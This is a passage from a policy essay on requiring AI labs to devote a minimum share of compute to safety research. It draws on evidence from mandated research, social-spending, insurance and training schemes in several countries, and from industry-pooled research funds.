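The programme has funded a great deal of research capacity. By 2024 ANP had accredited 1,112 research units at 207 Brazilian institutions, and its training scheme had supported more than 10,000 people over 25 years. Brazil's energy planning agency attributes about 60 percent of recent research investment in the energy sector to the obligations that ANP regulates.

For the best-known evaluation, *Oil sector and technological development*, Mancini and Paz Antolín (2018) interviewed 73 people who knew the sector and surveyed 156 project coordinators. They concluded that the clause had boosted scientific research, technological capabilities and innovation, strengthened Petrobras's contribution to technological development, and brought in new participants. They also found that it had done little for relations between oil companies and service companies, and that technology-based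 firms had played only a minor role.

The project coordinators had reason to view favourably a rule that funded their work. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the research would have happened without the clause. This is a serious gap because Petrobras has had its own large research centre since the 1960s and would surely have done some of the research anyway.

### Brazil's electricity law

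Law 9.991 of 2000 imposed a similar duty on electricity companies. Generators and transmission companies must put at least 1 percent of their net operating revenue toward research, with exemptions for wind, solar, biomass and small hydroelectric plants. Distributors must also contribute 1 percent, but they divide it between research and programmes that help customers use less electricity. The law scheduled an increase in research's share to three quarters, but Congress repeatedly postponed it, and the split has been equal for most of the law's life.

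Since 2004, companies have chosen the projects for 40 percent of the research money, under the supervision of ANEEL, the electricity regulator. Another 40 percent has gone to the national science fund and 20 percent to the energy ministry for planning studies. A generator with R$1 billion in net revenue would owe R$10 million and spend R$4 million of that on its own projects. Governments often held back large parts of the science fund to meet budget targets, until Congress restricted the practice in 2021.

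Distributors can pass the cost on to customers through regulated tariffs, so they have had little reason to oppose the research duty or to make the research profitable. An AI lab could not count on recovering the cost of a minimum safety share, because its customers could switch to a rival that the requirement did not cover.

ANEEL at first approved research programmes in advance. From 2008 it let companies start projects without approval and judged them at the end. If ANEEL rejected the spending, the company had to put the money back into its research account, with interest. This spared ANEEL from reviewing every plan, but companies now risked paying for a project twice, so leaving the money in the account was safer than spending it.

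Companies built up large balances of unspent research and efficiency money. In September 2020, after the pandemic had cut electricity demand and put pressure on tariffs, the government issued a decree redirecting the money not committed to projects to a fund that holds down electricity bills. Congress turned the decree into Law 14.120 in March 2021. The law also let the government divert up to 30 percent of new research and efficiency money until the end of 2025. In 2021 ANEEL ordered companies to transfer about R$2.2 billion of accumulated money.

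The government's argument was hard to answer, since customers had paid for research that nobody was doing. A safety floor that let labs carry over unused compute or money would be open to the same argument, most likely during a downturn or a scare over the AI race, when somebody would have a more urgent use for those resources. Compute has one advantage over money here, because a lab cannot store last year's unused GPU-hours and can only owe them.

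Ipea, a Brazilian government research institute, published the fullest early evaluation in 2011, using project records and data on companies, researchers and patents. The programme had supported many projects and drawn universities into power-sector research, but it had produced few patents and involved too few of the equipment makers that could have turned results into products. Patents are an imperfect measure because a distributor might use a better way of detecting faults without patenting it. ANEEL has since introduced five-year strategic plans and begun to judge companies more by the results of their whole research portfolio.

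### Newfoundland's guidelines

In Canada, a regulator later turned a vague research duty into a numerical requirement. A 1987 law required companies that wanted to develop oil off Newfoundland to submit a plan that included spending on research, education and training in the province, but it set no amount. The Hibernia and Terra Nova projects had their plans approved on that basis and began producing oil in 1997 and 2002.

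The offshore petroleum board worried that research spending would fall once the projects had been built, so in 2004 it issued guidelines that set a minimum for each project. During production, a project had to spend at least the same share of its revenue on research as Canada's oil industry had averaged over five years, according to national statistics. If the industry had spent 0.4 percent of its revenue on research, a project that earned C$4 billion would have had to spend C$16 million. The board made compliance a condition of the permit to produce oil, and losing that permit is a much stronger threat than interest on a late payment.

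An industry average is easy to defend because it asks a company to do only what its peers already do, but it would be unstable among a handful of AI labs. Suppose three labs of equal size give 2, 4 and 12 percent of their compute to safety. The average is 6 percent, so the first two have to rise to 6. That raises the average to 8, and they would have to keep rising towards 12. The third lab could stop these increases by cutting its own share to 6 percent, which would also free some of its compute. Newfoundland avoided this problem because two projects had little effect on a national average.

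The project operators challenged the guidelines in court, arguing that the board could not add a spending requirement after approving their plans. They lost at trial in 2007 and on appeal in 2008, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case in 2009.

Two American investors in the projects, Mobil (part of ExxonMobil) and Murphy Oil, had meanwhile brought a claim against Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The treaty barred governments from making investors buy local goods or services. Canada had listed the 1987 legislation as an exception, but in 2012 two of the three arbitrators in *Mobil and Murphy Oil v. Canada* decided that the exception did not cover the new guidelines. All three rejected a separate claim that Canada had treated the companies unfairly.

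In 2015 the tribunal awarded the companies about C$17 million plus interest. It compensated them only for research spending they would not have made in the ordinary course of business, so the arbitrators had to work out how much research the rule had added. Inspectors of a safety floor would likewise want to know how much safety work the floor had added, but they would rarely have the internal documents and witnesses available in a lawsuit.

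The award left the guidelines in force, and the board kept enforcing them. Mobil brought a second claim for its later spending, and Canada settled the claim in 2020 for C$35 million. Federal taxpayers thus paid for some of the research that the board had required of the companies.

Some of the money paid for lasting facilities, including a centre for Arctic engineering research in St. John's. No published evaluation appears to compare patents, productivity or university research under the guidelines with what would have happened without them.

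The companies won in arbitration because the research had to take place in Newfoundland. A safety floor that let labs do the work anywhere would avoid that objection. The operators' complaint in the Canadian courts would be harder to avoid, since adding a percentage to an existing licence would change the terms after the companies had invested. A government that expects to want a safety floor could reduce that problem by writing a low percentage, and a procedure for raising it, into its first licences.

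## Natural experiments on required spending shares

Economists have used natural experiments, in which a rule changes for some firms but not for similar ones, to study spending ratios in other fields. The unaffected firms provide the comparison that the evaluation of Brazil's oil clause lacked. These studies cover spending on research in China, social causes in India and medical care in the United States. In each country, firms reported spending more on the required activity, but they also responded in ways that lawmakers had not wanted.

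### Relabelling in China

China taxes the profits of certified high-tech firms at 15 percent instead of the usual 25 percent. To qualify, a firm must spend at least a set share of its sales on research. The lower rate then applies to all of its profit, so reaching the threshold can save a firm far more than the extra research costs. Suppose a firm has sales of 1 billion yuan, a profit of 100 million and a threshold of 3 percent. Raising its research spending from 29 million yuan to 30 million would save it about 10 million in tax.

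In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Among firms that reported research, unusually many spent at or just above the share of sales required for a tax cut, a pattern economists call bunching. Since 2008 the required share has depended on a firm's sales. Small firms bunched only at 6 percent, medium firms only at 4 percent and large firms only at 3 percent. Large foreign-owned firms already had low tax rates before 2008 and did not bunch then. They began to bunch at 3 percent after a reform removed their special rates, which is strong evidence that the tax cut caused the bunching.

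Chen and colleagues estimated the size of the response by fitting a smooth curve to the firms too far from a threshold to be affected. The curve showed what firms near a threshold would probably have reported without the tax cut.

| Annual sales | Research threshold (share of sales) | Increase in reported research near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative expenses at the threshold |
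| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50 million yuan | 6% | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
| Over 200 million yuan | 3% | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

The last column is evidence of relabelling. Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, together with costs such as office equipment and business travel. These other expenses were abruptly lower among firms that had just reached the threshold, whereas they would have stayed about the same if firms had only done more research. For large firms, the drop equalled about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues found no such drop at the thresholds for other sizes of firm, and no sign that firms had misreported their sales. Some firms may really have cut office costs to pay for research, but assuming that this explained a quarter of the drop barely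 changed the main results.

They then built a model in which each firm weighs the cost of real research against the risk of punishment for relabelling, and fitted it to the data for large firms. They estimated that firms drawn in by the tax cut had relabelled an average of 24.2 percent of the research they reported. The share was 4.3 percent for a firm at the tenth percentile and 42.3 percent at the ninetieth. The median firm's real research rose by 16.4 percent.

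Relabelling made up 24.2 percent of all the research spending these firms reported, but probably a much larger share of the increase. Suppose a large firm reports research spending of exactly 3 percent of sales. If 24.2 percent of that is relabelled, its real research spending is 2.27 percent of sales. If real spending has risen by 16.4 percent, it started at 1.95 percent of sales. Reported spending has therefore risen by 1.05 percentage points, and relabelling accounts for 0.73 points, or about 70 percent of the increase. This is only a rough estimate because it combines an average with a median.

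The real research was still useful. Chen and colleagues estimated that doubling it would raise a firm's productivity by 9 percent. Real research rose by much less than that, and many firms near the threshold did not take part, so average productivity among firms in the affected range rose by about 0.8 percent.

#### How exposed a compute floor would be

A compute floor would probably lead to more relabelling than the Chinese tax cut did, because a mixed AI project is much harder to classify than business travel. In the Chinese model, firms that found it hardest to expand their research relabelled the most. A lab would be in a similar position if it had to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent within a few months, before its researchers had enough good safety projects to run.

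A larger reward for meeting a required share could increase relabelling. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with a 6 percent threshold, cutting the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabelled share of research by almost 10 percentage points. A harsher penalty for missing a safety floor would likewise make relabelling more rewarding, unless the penalty for false records also rose.

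Because there are few frontier labs, auditors of a safety floor could examine each one far more closely than Chinese tax officials can examine thousands of manufacturers. Chen and colleagues found that if relabelling is common, a threshold can produce real research at a lower cost than an ordinary tax credit, because inspectors can concentrate on the few firms that apply.

Auditors could not detect bunching by comparing so few labs, but they could look for the same pattern in one lab's records over time. Suppose a lab's safety share rises by 10 points in the week the floor takes effect, and its compute for generating training data falls by 10 points that same week. If the same people are running the same code, the lab has probably just reclassified the work as safety. The auditors would need records from before the floor began, which is a good reason to require compute reports well in advance.

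### A floor that became a ceiling in India

India's Companies Act of 2013 required firms above a certain size to spend at least 2 percent of their profit, averaged over three years, on social causes such as education, health and the environment, or explain why they had spent less. The rule took effect in the financial year that ended in March 2015. It covered any firm with a net profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000), as well as firms with high sales or net worth. India made the spending compulsory in 2021.

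In *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, Dharmapala and Khanna (2016) compared listed firms that the rule covered with firms it did not, before and after it took effect. The proportion of covered firms that reported any social spending rose by about 33 percentage points relative to the others. Most firms did not have to disclose this spending before 2015, and Dharmapala and Khanna counted missing figures as zero, so part of the rise could reflect better reporting.

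The data on the largest firms were better, because India's securities regulator had required the top 100 to disclose their social spending a year earlier. Of these, 55 had made a profit and published complete figures for both years.

| Spending before the rule | Firms | Average share of profit, 2014 | Average share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 (rupees) | Total, 2015 (rupees) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
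| Below 2% of profit | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 billion | 22.6 billion |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 billion | 13.0 billion |

The firms that had been below 2 percent increased their spending by 8.5 billion rupees, while the firms that had already met the target cut theirs by 3.4 billion, offsetting 40 percent of the increase.

This result comes from only ten firms. Dharmapala and Khanna also had no comparison group for it, because all of the largest firms were subject to the rule. High spenders might have cut back anyway after an unusually generous year, as their spending returned to the average of about 1 percent of profit. But in that case firms spending between 1 and 2 percent should have cut back too, and they instead raised their spending by about 0.4 percentage points. By 2015 many firms had moved to 2 percent, some from above and others from below.

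Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that generous firms may have been using their spending to stand out. A firm that gives 4 percent looks very different from rivals that give nothing. If the law makes its rivals give 2 percent, the firm might have to give 8 percent to look equally generous, and may decide that is too expensive. Or managers may have treated the number in the law as the normal amount. Similarly, after the US Congress limited the tax deduction for executives' ordinary pay to $1 million in 1993, some firms that had been paying their chief executives less raised their salaries to $1 million.

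#### A low floor and a generous lab

The ceiling effect would be a particular danger with a low floor. Suppose three labs of equal size use 2, 2 and 12 percent of their research compute for safety, and the government sets a floor of 5 percent. The first two labs each have to add 3 points, for a total gain of 6. If the third lab cuts its excess over the floor by about 70 percent, as the generous Indian firms did, it falls from 12 to about 7 percent, and the net gain is only about 1 point. A 25 percent floor would pose much less of this risk at first, because no leading lab is known to be above it.

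Labs face stronger competition than most Indian firms, so they would have more reason to drop to the minimum, as teams do in the race model when nobody knows anyone's capabilities. But labs get more out of safety research than most Indian firms seem to have got out of social spending. When news of the planned mandate broke in August 2010, the share prices of firms just above the profit threshold fell by 2.6 to 3.3 percent relative to those of firms just below it. Permanently losing 2 percent of profit should reduce a firm's value by about 2 percent, so investors apparently expected firms to get nothing back and to pay administrative costs as well. This estimate is only borderline statistically significant, but *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?* (Manchiraju and Rajgopal, 2017) estimated a larger fall of 4.1 percent. A lab that makes its models more reliable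 can sell that improvement to customers, so it has a reason to do some safety research above the minimum.

A common floor could also weaken the race to the top that Amodei describes, because a responsible lab would stand out less. Publishing each lab's exact share, rather than just whether it passed, might preserve some of this distinction. In India, though, the large firms cut their spending even though they had to disclose it. A rule could instead forbid a lab from letting its share fall below its own recent average, but a lab that expected such a rule would have a reason to keep its share low until the rule took effect.

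India's experience also suggests that firms may fund a required activity by cutting a related one. Covered firms became less likely to advertise, which would make sense if advertising and the required spending both bought goodwill. If a minimum safety share counted only research, a lab could take the extra compute for that research from safeguards such as misuse monitors, which would raise its safety share but make its products less safe.

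### Higher costs in American health insurance

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health law, requires insurers to spend a minimum share of their premiums on medical care. Since 2011 the minimum has been 80 percent for policies sold to individuals and small employers and 85 percent for those sold to large employers. An insurer that falls short has to refund the difference to its customers. For example, under an 80 percent minimum, an insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $79 in medical claims owes its customers $1. Insurers refunded more than $1 billion for 2011.

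An insurer can meet the ratio by lowering premiums, as lawmakers hoped, or by paying more in claims. *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) tested which happened. It compared insurers whose ratio averaged below the new minimum in the five years up to 2010 with insurers that were already above it or exempt. If the first group's costs rose faster from 2011, after allowing for earlier trends, the rule was the most likely reason.

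In the market for individual policies, the insurers that had been below the minimum raised their ratios by an average of 7.3 percentage points, close to their full shortfall of about 8 points. Their medical claims per customer rose by an average of about 7 percent more than expected. This effect grew from about 5 percent in 2011 to 11 percent in 2013. Premiums did not clearly change over the three years, although one version of the analysis shows a fall in 2011 that later faded. In the group market, claims rose by about 2 percent, but that estimate is imprecise.

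In this case, most of the extra spending on the required activity, medical claims, was real. Insurers might have raised their ratios by recording administrative costs as claims, but Cicala and colleagues reject this as the main explanation because administrative costs changed far too little to account for the rise in claims.

#### Why an insurer would let its costs rise

Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums under an 80 percent minimum and pays $75 in claims. It refunds $5 and keeps $20 for administration and profit. If it negotiates lower hospital prices and cuts claims to $70, it refunds $10 and still keeps $20, so it pays for the negotiations but gets none of the savings. If it stops negotiating and claims rise to $80, it refunds nothing and again keeps $20.

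Once the insurer is at the minimum, higher claims can increase its profit. For every extra $4 it pays in claims, it may keep another $1, as long as customers will pay $5 more in premiums. Regulated electricity and telephone companies used to have a similar incentive to inflate their costs, because regulators set their prices at a markup over those costs.

Higher claims may still have helped patients if insurers paid for more treatment or covered a larger part of the bill. But insurers could also have paid doctors and hospitals more for the same care. Cicala and colleagues could not separate these possibilities and do not say whether the public gained or lost overall. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase probably reduced what patients paid themselves. Other parts of the health law also took effect around 2011 and could have affected the two groups of insurers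 differently.

A higher ratio is therefore weak evidence that the rule worked as intended. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the government agency that runs the programme, has nevertheless cited rising ratios as a sign of success. It estimated customers' savings by calculating what premiums would have been if insurers had kept their old ratios at today's medical costs. That method takes the higher costs as given, although the rule may have helped to cause them.

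#### Wasted GPU-hours

A floor requiring labs to use at least 25 percent of their research compute for safety would create much the same incentive as the insurance rule. Suppose a lab has 75 units for capabilities and 25 for safety, and its safety team finds a way to get the same results with 10. The lab cannot move the 15 units it saves to capabilities. If it wants to learn more about safety, it can use them for new experiments, which is the purpose of the floor, but a lab that only wants to comply has no reason to look for the savings.

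Automated research would make it very easy to waste compute. An insurer needs doctors and patients before it can pay more claims, but AI agents could repeat a safety experiment 100 times when 5 would do, or run it on the largest model when a small one would give the same answer. An auditor who checked only the categories would find nothing wrong, because the work would be real safety research with a correct label. The extra compute would benefit nobody, whereas an insurer's extra dollar at least reaches a patient, doctor or hospital.

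Measuring the floor in GPU-hours instead of money would stop labs from inflating their reported safety spending through internal pricing. Under a floor measured in money, a lab could double its reported spending by raising the internal price of a GPU-hour from $3 to $6, without running any more experiments. Auditors could also check whether safety jobs used as much of each chip's capacity as capabilities jobs did. This would expose a lab that left its safety chips half idle, but not one that kept them busy with needlessly repeated experiments.

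The floor should apply to compute a lab has used, because a lab can too easily fall short of its plans. Before 2011, 29 American states had their own minimums for the share of premiums that health insurers spent on care, but regulators often judged compliance by the costs insurers predicted when they asked to raise premiums. In states that set a minimum of at least 75 percent for individual policies, insurance plans that missed the minimum made up more than 40 percent of that market in 2010.

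### What counts as improving quality

The federal rule lets insurers count some spending on quality improvement as well as medical claims, to avoid discouraging work such as preventing medical errors. Marketing and executives' salaries do not count. Georgetown CHIR's *Questionable Quality Improvement Expenses Drive Proposed Changes to Medical Loss Ratio Reporting* describes how insurers, regulators and consumer advocates have struggled over which expenses qualify. For example, bonuses to doctors and hospitals can count, and insurers often tie them to performance.

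Overheads were disputed because almost any office cost supports quality improvement in some small way. According to ACA Signups' *NBPP 2023 Part 6*, CMS decided that insurers could count as quality spending only expenses directly related to improving care, such as the salaries of staff who do that work. CMS later applied similar limits to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Myers and Stauffer's *Prohibited Costs in QIA (§§ 438.8(e)(3)(i) and 457.1203(c))*, an accounting firm's guide, lists wall art, company parties and marketing among the costs that insurers may not include. If an insurer says it cannot separate its overheads from its quality spending, the state should reject the whole amount.

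Labs have overheads in compute too. A safety team studies models that the company trained for other reasons, and it shares the costs of storage, testing systems and failed hardware with other teams. If a lab could assign part of these costs to safety, it might report several extra percentage points without doing any more research. Suppose it uses 50 percent of its research compute to train a flagship model and says that a tenth of the model's use is for safety studies. It could then claim 5 percentage points, which would be enough to meet a 5 percent floor without any other safety work.

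The Medicaid approach would work well for such claims. A lab could count the GPU-hours that safety experiments used directly, but not shared compute that it could not separate. This would make the lab responsible for keeping good records, which it controls.

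## Pooled funds, pay-or-play and tradable credits

A lab that has run out of good safety experiments may waste compute to meet its minimum safety share. A regulator could let it comply in one of three other ways. Rival labs could all pay into a common fund for pooled research. Under pay-or-play, each lab could choose between doing the research and paying. With tradable credits, a lab that did more than the minimum could sell the excess to one that did less. All three assume that safety research is worth about the same wherever it happens, which is doubtful for AI.

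### How two American industries pooled their research

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) began as the electricity industry's alternative to a federal agency. According to EPRI Journal's *An Enduring Mission* (2022), a blackout in 1965 cut off power to 30 million people in the United States and Canada, and in 1971 Congress proposed a research agency funded by a tax on electricity bills. The utilities offered to finance and manage a nonprofit institute instead, and Congress accepted.

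Each EPRI member paid dues under a formula based on its customers, generating capacity and revenue. In return, it received all the results and could serve on EPRI's committees and board. At the peak, members owned about 90 percent of the country's generating capacity, according to National Academies Press' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development*. Most could recover their dues from customers. Most also faced little competition, so a utility lost nothing when others used the same discovery.

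The board set the dues and the budget, and EPRI hired outside laboratories and firms to do the research. EPRI (1981) reported that 450 industry representatives regularly reviewed its programme. It also had a 25-member council, including seven utility commissioners, to represent the public, but the council could only advise. A fund for AI safety would need to give outsiders more influence, because the public would bear much of the risk if the AI developers chose the wrong research.

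Funding for EPRI fell when utilities began preparing for deregulation in the 1990s. GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony from Congress's audit office, put members' contributions at $424 million in 1994 and $300 million in 1996, adjusted for inflation. Of the 80 companies GAO contacted, 12 left EPRI in those years, while most stayed but paid less. Utilities were moving money to private projects with quick returns because a joint discovery might now help a competitor more than the company that paid for it. Support for a similar programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shifted after California and other states began considering deregulation (MIT 1998).

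Pressures other than competition also pushed research towards short-term work. EPRI started with long-term research, but by 1981 it had already moved heavily towards more immediate problems.

EPRI survived by letting members choose what to fund. Staff drew up a menu of projects, and each went ahead only if enough companies bought a share. Companies that did not pay for a project could not see its results. EPRI's managers recognised that nobody would buy long or risky projects this way, so the board reserved about 12 percent of the budget for them. The menu made the research more practical. In the 1980s, only about a tenth of the results in some areas were widely used within three to five years. National Academies Press reports that requiring buyers in advance largely ended the concern about unused results.

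By 2022 EPRI worked with 450 energy companies in 45 countries. It still sells research by the programme. Its 2025 price list for a Kentucky power cooperative itemises what the cooperative had funded and sets a minimum payment of $250,000 for non-nuclear work.

An AI safety fund could not safely copy the rule that kept EPRI's members paying. If the fund discovered a better way to detect deception and withheld it from labs that had not contributed, those labs' models would be more dangerous than necessary. The fund would have to give away its most important results and find another way to make labs pay.

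#### A charge that customers learned to avoid

A compulsory charge funded the Gas Research Institute (GRI) from the beginning. The industry formed it in 1976, during a gas shortage, encouraged by the federal energy regulator, FERC. From 1978 to 1992, pipelines added the same small charge to every unit of gas they carried and passed the money to GRI. Like EPRI, GRI hired others to do the research, but FERC had to approve its programme in advance.

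The charge stopped working when customers gained the power to demand discounts. Each pipeline still owed GRI a fixed sum, so its shareholders had to pay whatever its customers no longer paid, and two pipelines resigned. In 1993 FERC approved a settlement that let pipelines take any discount out of the GRI charge first and hand over only what they had collected. FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997) explains that this made the funding voluntary in practice, and that the funding became narrower and less stable than ever.

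At a public conference that year, the economist William Hogan, a member of GRI's board, described the problem as free riding. Each company could expect to benefit from the research whether or not it paid, but if none paid, nobody would do the research. Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC asked to solve GRI funding woes* quotes another participant who saw only two options: a compulsory charge that no pipeline could discount, or a fully voluntary subscription.

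FERC proposed the compulsory charge for research with widely shared benefits, but opponents forced a compromise. The agreement described in Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998) would cut industry funding from $164 million in 1998 to $60 million a year by 2002 and end the compulsory charge after 2004.

GRI's successor tried to bring the charge back at 0.56 cents per dekatherm, the unit in which pipelines bill for gas, to raise $48 million a year. A home using 60 dekatherms a year would have paid about 34 cents, and a factory using 20 million would have paid $112,000. Groups representing large industrial users were among the opponents. The successor argued that it was a separate organisation and not bound by the agreement, although it shared a president and a general counsel with GRI. FERC rejected the application in its *Order on Application for Advance Approval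 of a Research and Development Program* (2004).

Many research managers at electricity companies told GAO that they disliked new charges, but that a charge on all electricity entering the grid would be fairer than a system in which some of their rivals paid nothing. A pooled fund for AI safety would raise the same concern about rivals from the start, because the labs already compete and can't count on passing the cost to customers.

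GRI's record also shows how an industry's shared interests can shape a pooled fund. At the 1997 conference, GRI's defenders pointed out that gas heated 67 percent of new homes, which the gas industry's trade association credited mainly to better technology. The industry's success had little to do with the shortage that GRI was created to relieve. Labs on the board of a safety fund might similarly prefer research that makes AI easier to sell, such as better instruction following, to research that might show a model is too dangerous to release.

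### What AI companies pool today

AI developers already finance some joint research, which antitrust law treats more leniently than most agreements between rivals. Their AI Safety Fund has raised just over $10 million since October 2023. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund has made two rounds of grants and will spend the rest on narrow projects on urgent problems.

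In its second round, the fund asked for proposals in late 2024, received more than 100, and announced 11 grants worth over $5 million about a year later, in December 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the organisation running the fund closed during this period and the Forum had to take over.

The Alignment Project, led by the British government's AI Security Institute, is larger. It awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business support it, along with government bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia and private donors. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That February 2026 announcement also promised a second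 round, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports that Nvidia will donate $50 million worth of compute a year for five years to British academic labs that study the safety of AI agents.

To compare these sums with a floor, suppose a lab has the equivalent of one million H100 chips and an hour on each costs $2. A year of its compute would cost 1,000,000 × 8,760 × $2, or about $17.5 billion, and a 5 percent floor would yield $876 million a year.

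| Source | Amount | Time one lab's 5% floor would take to yield as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Fund, total since 2023 | just over $10 million | 4 days |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million (about $36 million) | 15 days |
| Nvidia's pledge, per year | $50 million | 21 days |

The $2 price is an assumption, but no plausible price would close the gap. At half that price, one lab's floor would still match the whole AI Safety Fund in just over a week. EPRI is the closest precedent for a pool as large as a floor would create. Contributions to it in 1994 came to roughly $900 million in today's money. Most of the American electricity industry contributed to that total, whereas a 5 percent floor would raise about as much from one lab.

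The comparison is slightly unfair because the grants also pay for researchers. A floor measured in compute would not cover salaries, and outside researchers might struggle to use all the chips. The lab in the example would owe the full-time use of 50,000 H100s. Divided among 60 projects, that would be more than 800 each, far more than most university groups can use. A common body would need a large research staff or a lot of automated research to use them.

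### What training levies bought

Governments have used pay-or-play for decades to make employers train their workers. France's law of July 1971 required firms with at least ten employees to spend 0.8 percent of their wage bill on training or pay the shortfall. The minimum later rose to 1.5 percent. By the early 1990s, these firms were spending about 3 percent on average, so the rule mostly affected the smaller ones that stayed near the minimum.

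French firms had to document their spending on training, and a course with an invoice was much easier to document than coaching from a colleague. The law therefore favoured formal courses, even when coaching would have taught people more. France ended the spending requirement in a 2014 reform and kept a smaller compulsory contribution.

Quebec adopted a similar law in 1995. Employers with payrolls above a threshold must spend 1 percent of payroll on training or pay the difference into a public fund. For a time the rule covered payrolls as small as C$250,000. An employer that size had to spend only C$2,500 a year, and the paperwork could easily cost more than the training. Quebec raised the threshold to C$1 million in 2004 and C$2 million in 2015.

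In Statistics Canada's surveys, participation in job-related training rose more in Quebec than in Canada as a whole between 1997 and 2002. This is better evidence than employers' declarations because it comes from workers. But the surveys measured formal training, so part of the rise could be informal training that employers had turned into courses. Quebec also lets employers count trainees' wages during training, which helps a firm reach 1 percent with training it already provided.

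The British version produced the clearest evidence of relabelling. Since 2017, employers with a wage bill above £3 million have paid a levy of 0.5 percent on the excess and can reclaim the money only to fund apprenticeships. In England, new apprenticeships fell from about 495,000 in the year before the levy to 376,000 in the year after, though the government changed other rules at the same time. The National Audit Office found in 2019 that some employers had replaced their graduate schemes and management courses with apprenticeships. EDSK, a think tank that wanted the levy reformed, estimated in 2020 that £1.2 billion had gone to courses that were apprenticeships in name only. The government has since stopped paying for most master's-level apprenticeships for people over 21.

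If a lab could draw its payments back for its own safety projects, it would have the same reason to relabel its existing work as safety research. It could not recover the money this way if the payments went to an independent fund and stayed there. But it could still relabel work to avoid paying, and a higher price would make this more tempting. An inspector would therefore still have to check the research of any lab that chose not to pay.

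A 2003 reform in Colombia required larger firms to take on apprentices or pay a fee. Caicedo, Espinosa and Seibold (2022), in *Unwilling to Train?*, found that firms in high-skill sectors tended to avoid apprentices, while those in low-skill sectors sought them out. Apprentices were cheap labour for some firms and expensive to train for others. Under a similar rule for AI, the labs that found safety research most disruptive would probably pay rather than do it, and they might be the ones racing hardest.

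### Certificates for renewable electricity

The UK's Renewables Obligation combined tradable certificates with a buy-out payment. From April 2002, electricity suppliers in Great Britain had to present certificates for a rising share of their sales, starting at 3 percent. Renewable generators earned one certificate per megawatt-hour and sold them to suppliers. A supplier short of certificates paid a buy-out price, initially £30 for each one missing. The regulator then divided this money among all suppliers in proportion to the certificates they had presented.

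In 2003–04, suppliers presented only about 56 percent of the certificates required. For each certificate it presented, a supplier avoided the £30.51 buy-out price and received £22.92 from the fund, so a certificate was worth £53.43. The payments from the fund rewarded suppliers that had complied and automatically made certificates more valuable when they were scarce.

This gave renewable generators a reason to worry about producing enough certificates for everyone, because the refund would then disappear and surplus certificates would be worth very little. From 2009 the government set each year's obligation above the expected supply of certificates, so that there would normally be a shortage.

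Certificates also favoured the cheapest technologies, such as landfill gas and onshore wind, because every megawatt-hour earned the same number. In 2009 the government began giving more certificates to offshore wind and fewer to landfill gas. A credit for every GPU-hour of safety research would favour whatever work used the most GPU-hours for the least effort. A regulator could give more credit to harder research, but officials would have to decide which research deserved it, and labs would lobby them.

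Renewables grew from about 3 percent of UK electricity in 2002 to about a quarter in 2016, though other subsidies helped. The scheme closed to new projects in 2017. It had a great advantage over any market in safety research because a meter can measure megawatt-hours, and they are interchangeable whether they come from a wind farm or landfill gas.

### Two labs and a 20 percent floor

Suppose labs A and B each have compute equivalent to one million H100s. Call 1 percent of a lab's compute one unit, which costs $175 million a year at $2 per H100-hour. A 20 percent floor requires each lab to spend 20 units on safety research.

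A lab cares about the net cost of a unit, which is what it gives up minus what it gains from the research. The first few units cost little because the lab wants them anyway, and each additional unit costs more. Suppose A's net cost is $5 million for the first unit and rises by $5 million with each one after that. B has fewer safety researchers, so its cost starts at $15 million and rises by the same amount each time. The 20th unit costs A $100 million and B $300 million, and meeting the floor costs the two labs about $4 billion in total.

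With trading, A could do 30 units and B 10. A's 30th unit costs $150 million and B's 11th would have cost $165 million, so they would stop trading at a price of roughly $150 million. Together the labs would still do 40 units, but the total cost would fall to about $3 billion.

A buy-out price gives labs a third option, which is to pay into the fund. A lab will do its own research as long as the next unit costs less than both a credit and the buy-out price. After that, it will buy credits or pay into the fund, whichever is cheaper. The table assumes that the fund rents compute for safety research at $175 million a unit.

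| Buy-out price per unit | Units A does | Units B does | Credits B buys | Units paid for | Labs' own safety share | Share including the fund's research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 million | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| $120 million | 24 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 16% | 19% |
| $60 million | 12 | 4 | 0 | 24 | 8% | 12% |
| $30 million | 6 | 2 | 0 | 32 | 4% | 7% |

If the fee is $200 million per missing unit, neither lab pays into the fund. If it is $60 million, both labs pay, there are no credits to trade, and together they do only 16 of the 40 required units. The legal floor would still be 20 percent, but the labs would use 8 percent of their compute for safety. The fund could not make up the difference, because it would receive $60 million for each missing unit and need $175 million to replace it.

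Returning the money to the labs, as the British scheme did, would help about as much as renting compute. With a buy-out price of $60 million, each unit of research would also earn a refund of about $35 million. If the labs treated that refund as fixed, they would do about 25 units, or 13 percent of their compute, instead of 16. But with only two labs, each would get back a large part of its own payments, which would weaken its incentive to do research.

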